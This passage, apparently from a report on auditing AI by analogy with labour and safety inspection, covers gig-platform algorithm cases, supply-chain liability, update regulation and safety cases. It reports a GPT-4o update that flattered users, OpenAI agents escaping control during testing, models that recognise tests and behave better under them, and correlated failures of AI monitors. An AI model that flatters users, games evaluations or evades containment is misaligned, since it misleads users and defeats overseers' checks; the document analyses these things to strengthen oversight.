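Italy's data protection authority looked more closely at the software. It opened an investigation after news reports that Foodinho's system had sent a message closing the account of a 26-year-old rider who had died in a traffic accident during a delivery. Its officials visited the company for two days in December 2022 and two more in July 2023. Garante Privacy (2024), the authority's decision, records that an employee with the title Head Operations opened the platform for them.

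The authority found that the system assigned orders and blocked accounts automatically, without giving riders an adequate way to have a person review the decisions, and fined Foodinho €5 million. The platform belonged to a Spanish company in the Glovo group, and Foodinho had said in an earlier inspection that its parent company developed and ran the algorithm for assigning deliveries. An employee in Italy could show officials which information the system used and what it did to a particular rider, but someone who only operates a system can seldom explain exactly how it weighs a rider's distance against their score.

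In 2026 Milan prosecutors, again working with the Carabinieri's labour inspection unit, went further and accused Glovo of exploitation. According to L'Indipendente's *Caporalato e sfruttamento* (2026), they based their accusations on an analysis of the company's operating model and dozens of testimonies. They alleged that the app assigned the work, tracked riders constantly, measured their performance and availability, and tied pay to these measurements.

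Il Sole 24 Ore's *Gip validates commissioner of Glovo* reports that a judge confirmed the appointment of a judicial administrator for Glovo and ordered the company to introduce an algorithm "capable of guaranteeing" a lawful income, in a case concerning 40,000 riders. Weeks later the same judge approved similar control over Deliveroo, whose 20,000 riders allegedly earned €3 to €5 per delivery, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. These are measures taken during an investigation, not convictions. Eurofound's *Deliveroo Italy placed under judicial administration for labour exploitation* reports that Deliveroo said it was reviewing the documents and would cooperate.

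The order to Glovo resembles an improvement notice with a measurable result. An accountant can check whether riders earn enough under the new algorithm, because their earnings are recorded and the court can name a lawful minimum. Better pay per delivery may also make it easier for a rider to stop after eight hours. But the order does not limit how many deliveries the app may assign in an hour, and a court would struggle to set such a limit without evidence on traffic, distances and fatigue.

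Of these authorities, California's Labor Commissioner has probably come closest to addressing workload, in a case about warehouses. State law requires warehouse employers to give workers a written description of every quota that applies to them. In 2024 the Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 breaches at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas because it judged workers partly against their colleagues. The law also bans quotas that prevent people from taking breaks or using the toilet, but the fine was for the missing descriptions, and the Birmingham case also rested on missing documents.

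No labour inspectorate appears to have published a direct test of how an algorithm affects workload. An inspector could run a fairly simple one by choosing 200 past shifts from the log, comparing the time the system allowed for each task with the time the task took, and interviewing some of the workers. If the employer had changed a setting, the inspector could compare shifts before and after the change.

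### Whose skills the inspectors used

The Italian labour inspectors had help from prosecutors, who could use criminal procedure to obtain evidence, and from the social security and accident insurance bodies, which dealt with the contributions employers owed. None of these partners specialises in software. The data protection authority relied partly on its Spanish counterpart for technical questions in an earlier investigation of Foodinho, which the Spanish authority joined because the platform's owner was in Spain.

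Some of the technical work came from outside government. Researchers with links to the labour movement analysed the data that Glovo's app sent from riders' phones, and the European Trade Union Institute published an account of their investigation in 2023. Their method doesn't require the company's permission or its source code. Researchers can use it to learn that an app reports a rider's location outside working hours, but not how a server in another country chooses who gets the next order.

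HSE is building expertise through an internal group on AI, forums with other regulators, and work with industry and academics. It also obtained funding from Britain's AI Security Institute to study AI in the supply chains of low-carbon technologies. A joint inspection of a rostering program would be a natural next step, since the institute's staff know how to test AI models and HSE's inspectors know how to examine workloads, but HSE has not announced one.

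An inspectorate that borrows specialists still has to tell them what to look for. For example, an engineer can establish that a home care scheduling program allows four minutes between visits, but a labour inspector would ask whether that includes parking and what happens to the carer's remaining visits when a client has fallen.

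## How a deployed AI system differs from a workplace

A labour inspector who finds an overloaded home care office can expect its manager to have some control over the rota. The office will probably be much the same in six months, and its mistakes will not spread to the office in the next town. An AI auditor can rely much less on these conditions. But the auditor can copy a system and run it again, which a labour inspector cannot do with a workplace.

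### Responsibility split among several firms

The supermarket chain from the earlier example may buy its ranking program from a software company that built it on another firm's general-purpose model. If the program marks down parents, the cause could be the model's training, the software company's instructions or the chain's cutoff for rejecting people. An employer usually controls the corresponding parts of a workplace, so an inspector can send it a single improvement notice. An AI authority must first work out which firm could carry out such a notice.

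That can be hard to establish from outside. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model developers and used public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations. Public documents omit private deals, so such a map can suggest whom a firm depends on, but not what their contract allows. Deployers may know little more. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers do not share what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, and sometimes do not know they have created one.

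Auditing methods lag behind this division of labour. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on auditing how the parts of AI systems work together. Nearly two-thirds proposed a method rather than applying one. They cite a finding that 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI examine the model, while only 3 per cent examine the full system.

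Safety regulators have dealt with shared responsibility for decades on building sites, where several firms may work near the same unguarded edge. Under OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999), American inspectors can penalise more than one firm for the same hazard, depending on each firm's role. The table adds a possible equivalent for the hiring program.

| Role | On a building site | With a hiring program |
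|---|---|---|
| Creating | The firm that damaged the guardrail | The firm whose design or settings introduced the bias |
| Exposing | The firm whose own staff work near the edge | The chain whose applicants the program ranks |
| Correcting | The contractor hired to maintain guardrails | The software company, if its contract covers corrections |
| Controlling | The general contractor | Unclear |

A contract does not necessarily free a firm from responsibility for safety. OSHA gives the example of a construction manager whose contract gives it authority over the schedule but not over safety. If the manager makes a subcontractor start before the guardrails are up, OSHA can still penalise the manager. A subcontractor that has no authority to fix a hazard must ask the responsible firm to fix it, and must also tell its own workers about the hazard and protect them in other ways.

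By the same reasoning, being unable to retrain the program would not excuse the supermarket chain. The chain could ask for a correction, tell its recruiters about the fault and have them read the affected applications in the meantime. The controlling role is harder to assign, because the chain can stop using the program, the software company can change the program but not the model, and the model's developer may not know that the chain exists.

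The American policy would also do little about overload. OSHA has no standard on workload or stress, so it would have to rely on the general duty clause, under which it can cite only an employer whose own workers are exposed to the hazard. If pacing software overloaded warehouse workers, OSHA could cite their employer but not the software supplier.

British law places safety duties directly on suppliers. Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work to make it safe as far as reasonably practicable, test it as necessary and tell customers how to use it safely. If a serious risk emerges later, the supplier must send customers revised information. The duty covers only matters within the supplier's control, and HSE applies it where no more specific product law exists. Parliament wrote the section with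 machines in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers software sold on its own.

The EU has comparable duties for AI. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's use to a high-risk one. The original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Suppliers of models and other components, except some open-source suppliers, must agree in writing what help they will give.

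However, the original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, even if customers ignore that restriction. By contrast, a British machine supplier can pass on part of its duty only if the customer promises in writing to take specified safety steps. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, adds that the Act does not seem to require a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the provider may keep sending the firm unsuitable updates.

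Liability law offers another remedy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective software and components liable without proof of fault. The directive is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, and it covers medically recognised damage to mental health. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would go further and hold every contributor to an AI system liable for its share of the harm unless it can show otherwise, as some pollution clean-up laws do. Victims would then not have to trace responsibility through a supply chain in court. This would help less with diffuse harm, because few people would sue over a slightly lower chance of a job interview.

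### Updates between visits

A provider can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, so an audit may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Workplaces also change, but a reorganisation usually takes weeks and the staff notice it.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over two days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, though not all of them will have used the new version. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the third evening and began restoring the previous version the next day.

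OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no required test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. HSE criticised the University of Birmingham for similarly relying on favourable figures despite contrary evidence.

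The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. An auditor who examined each change separately might have approved them all.

OpenAI expected the update to have only a subtle effect, so it did not announce it. An authority that relied on notices from the provider would not have known to inspect the new version. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle changes. GPT-4o had received five major updates in less than a year, and a yearly audit would have examined only one of these versions.

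EU law addresses this by requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that alters the system's purpose or affects its compliance. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that providers do not put off improvements to avoid the paperwork. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow rule, supported or gave input to his research series. His concern is still reasonable, because a provider should not have to wait months to repair a security flaw.

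His own example shows how a routine update can still cause harm. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of each operation and another, from a different vendor, to monitor patients afterwards. The second system raises the alarm later for patients whom the first has rated low-risk. If the first vendor recalibrates its scores to make them more accurate for elderly patients, the second system may respond to the wrong warning signs, even though nobody has changed it. An inspector who checked each product separately could miss the fault, so someone has to test the two together after either changes.

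Small updates can also add up. Suppose each of ten updates makes the hiring program reject one more parent in every hundred. Each update looks minor, but together they make the program reject ten more parents in every hundred. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office could require a periodic check on whether small changes have amounted to a substantial one. The simplest check is to compare each new version with the one the auditor last examined, not the one just before it.

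Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, so they would have every certificate list those assumptions, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to require a new review. If the threshold were too low, popular systems would be permanently uncertified, but one set too high would have exempted the GPT-4o update from review, since its developer thought the update subtle.

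### Failures that happen everywhere at once

A badly planned rota at one call centre harms only the operators who work there, and inspectors can learn from the case before they visit the next workplace. A fault in a widely used model affects all its users within days. One audit can cover many deployments, but the authority may have little time to learn from early cases.

Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the redundancy and separable parts that would make failures easy to isolate and correct. For example, suppose a qualified parent applies to five employers, and each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of such applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance of five rejections is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five employers use the same program in the same way, it is 1 in 10. Each employer's error rate is the same in both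 cases, so an inspector who visited them one at a time would see no difference.

Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 proof that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would. It also describes research showing that equally accurate models often disagree about individuals. Employers could therefore use different programs without necessarily accepting less accurate ones, and someone misjudged by one program would have a better chance elsewhere.

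Buying models from different companies may not provide much variety. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some models had probably seen some of the answers in training, which may have affected the result. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance.

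This also weakens safeguards that use one AI model to check another. If two monitors each miss a proportion p of dangerous outputs, and their misses have a correlation of r, the proportion that both miss is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous outputs and their misses are uncorrelated, 1 per cent of dangerous outputs get past both. With a correlation of 0.8, 8.2 per cent get past both, so the second monitor adds very little. An auditor therefore has to test the monitors on the same cases and count how often they fail together, because this rate cannot be calculated from their separate error rates.

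Comparing providers with one another would not reveal a problem they all share, just as HSE's colour-coded benchmarks would not have revealed one shared by all employers. If every hiring program penalises parental leave, each will look normal beside the others. An authority also needs a fixed standard, such as the maximum share of paired applications in which someone loses a place because of leave.

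A provider can limit the damage by releasing an update to 1 per cent of users and waiting before extending it to the rest. This works for faults that appear quickly and that somebody measures. OpenAI tried its update on a small group, but it checked whether those users liked the model and found that they did.

### Users without a standing body

Chatbot users and rejected job applicants have no equivalent of the union that pursued the Birmingham case. Without one, inspectors lose a source of evidence and a party with an interest in seeing that the firm does what it promised.

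Companies' disclosures to investors do not fill the gap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents in which AI caused harm and compared 1,901 of them with the risks that the companies disclosed to American investors. The companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of these incidents. In half of the cases, they disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in their next regular filing.

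Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm mainly when someone can make them pay for it, and harm spread across the public seldom gives any one person a claim against them.

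The figures come from incidents that reached the press, and they leave out companies that did not file with the American securities regulator, including OpenAI. The researchers could not observe what each incident cost the company, so their explanation is an inference. They propose that public authorities impose fines, which would give investors a reason to care. But an authority has to learn about the harm before it can fine anyone, and users who do not know one another cannot easily report a pattern.

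Governments have created bodies to represent scattered customers before. In 2005 England and Wales set up the Consumer Council for Water. Water companies paid for it through their licence fees, and it could require them to provide information. A similar body for AI could employ specialists, read audit reports and ask why a provider had not corrected a fault. Its mandate would need to cover more than paying customers, because an applicant rejected by a program is not a customer of the company that sold it.

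### Catastrophes without a track record

Labour inspectorates know roughly how many people fall from roofs each year, so they can choose targets and see whether deaths decline. Nobody has comparable figures for catastrophes caused by advanced AI. If no catastrophe occurs in n independent years of operation, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. Twenty systems running for three years without a catastrophe, or 60 system-years, would be consistent with a risk of up to 5 per cent per system each year. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 system-years, and the systems would have changed long before then.

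Companies may calculate a system's risk from the failure rates of its safeguards. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million times. But if they all depend on the same model, a single weakness in it may disable all three. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that organisations often take low failure rates on trust, multiply them and then ignore the danger.

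*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* recommends an approach that does not require estimating such probabilities. Engineers identify the conditions that could lead to disaster in the worst circumstances, and design the system and the organisation to prevent those conditions. For AI agents, one such condition might be a test environment with a route to the open internet. An inspector can check whether the route exists without knowing how likely an agent is to use it.

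In some dangerous industries, governments require evidence of safety before a site starts running, rather than relying on occasional inspections afterwards. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the installation is safe enough for a particular use. The operator may not start until the regulator has accepted it. Inspectors then check whether the installation matches the document, and the operator needs approval for material changes.

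Nuclear operators also need a licence, and the regulator can attach conditions at every stage. A British reactor shut down for periodic maintenance may not restart without the regulator's consent. The operator has to make the case that the reactor is safe, rather than leaving an inspector to find a breach, as in an ordinary inspection. An equivalent rule for AI would require the developer of a highly capable model to obtain consent before a major update.

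Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to wait for this kind of approval. Licensing could be practical for a handful of developers, but requiring it of every firm that sells hiring software would be excessive. Britain makes the same distinction among workplaces and does not require a safety case for an accountant's office.

A safety case can also fail. In 2006 a fire on a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan killed all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case for AI is harder to make, because engineers understand steel and pressure much better than they understand why a model acts as it does. It may therefore have to rely more on containment, such as limits on what an agent can reach,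 than on predictions of the agent's behaviour.

The lack of a base rate matters less if someone inside the company already knows about the danger. Kroll and colleagues found that before many famous disasters, people had known of the risks but organisations had failed to act. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, for example, some engineers knew that cold could damage its rubber seals. Inspectors could uncover such warnings at an AI company through private interviews and records of overruled objections, both familiar tools of labour inspection. The important warnings are easier to identify in hindsight, because engineers also raise many concerns that never lead to an accident.

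Near misses provide some of the missing statistics. OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing is better evidence of how well its containment works than the absence of a catastrophe. Kroll and colleagues would probably accept this use of evidence from real systems, but they reject speculation about disasters from future AI because they think it distracts from existing hazards. Regulators who license a technology before its first disaster have to speculate to some extent, and the dispute is about how much weight to give disaster scenarios.

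### Systems that behave differently under test

An employer who expects an inspector can lower a warehouse's target work rate for the day, but the inspector may find out from old records or from the workers. An AI system may recognise a test from its content and behave better as a result, even if nobody at the company planned it, and it has no co-workers whom the auditor can ask about other days.

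Developers and independent testers have reported since 2025 that leading models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they recognise a test. The effect varies between models and tests, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Bad behaviour usually deserves more weight, unless the test was unlike anything the system would meet in use.

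Car regulators faced a deliberate version of this problem when Volkswagen installed software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and the EU added road tests to its approval rules in 2017. The closest equivalent to a road test for a chatbot is examining a random sample of real conversations, which Brundage and colleagues include among the safeguards for the highest levels of assurance.

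If a chatbot endorses a bad decision in 2 per cent of test conversations and 9 per cent of real ones, the auditor should first check whether the real users raised harder topics. If the gap remains among similar conversations, the test results are not a reliable guide to how the chatbot treats its users. Logs of real conversations help much less with catastrophic behaviour, because the auditor cannot wait for it to happen. For those risks, the authority needs limits that would still work if the system had concealed what it would do.

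### What auditors can copy, replay and log

An auditor can run an old version of an AI system if the provider has kept it, whereas a labour inspector has to reconstruct past working conditions from rosters and memories. OpenAI was able to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day because it had kept a copy, so an auditor could have put the same questions to that version and its replacement.

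An auditor can also use stored versions to find when a fault began. Suppose the hiring program has had 32 versions and the latest penalises parental leave. If the fault has persisted since it first appeared, the auditor can test a version in the middle, rule out half of the possibilities, and repeat. Five tests are enough to find the version that introduced the fault. The provider's records for that release may then show who approved the change and what they knew.

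The authority could even undo some of the harm by ordering the software company to run every application the faulty version rejected through the corrected one, and the supermarket chain to contact the applicants who should have been shortlisted.

An auditor can re-run a past case only if somebody kept the right records. The model's version number is not enough, because the result may also depend on the provider's instructions, the customer's settings, the user's earlier conversations and whatever the system found online that day. Many models also give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to run each case several times. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for a fault that takes a year to notice.

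A deployer may also lose the model its system depends on. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Even with perfect logs, a firm in that position could not rerun its past decisions for an inspector. The model's developer would therefore also have to be required to preserve old versions.

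Full logs of private conversations are also a privacy risk, since they may include details of users' illnesses, debts and quarrels. An authority could let auditors query the logs in a secure environment without taking copies away. Even then, replaying a conversation tests only the software. An auditor can find out what a franker chatbot would have told a user about a quarrel with her sister, but not whether the user would have called her sister afterwards.
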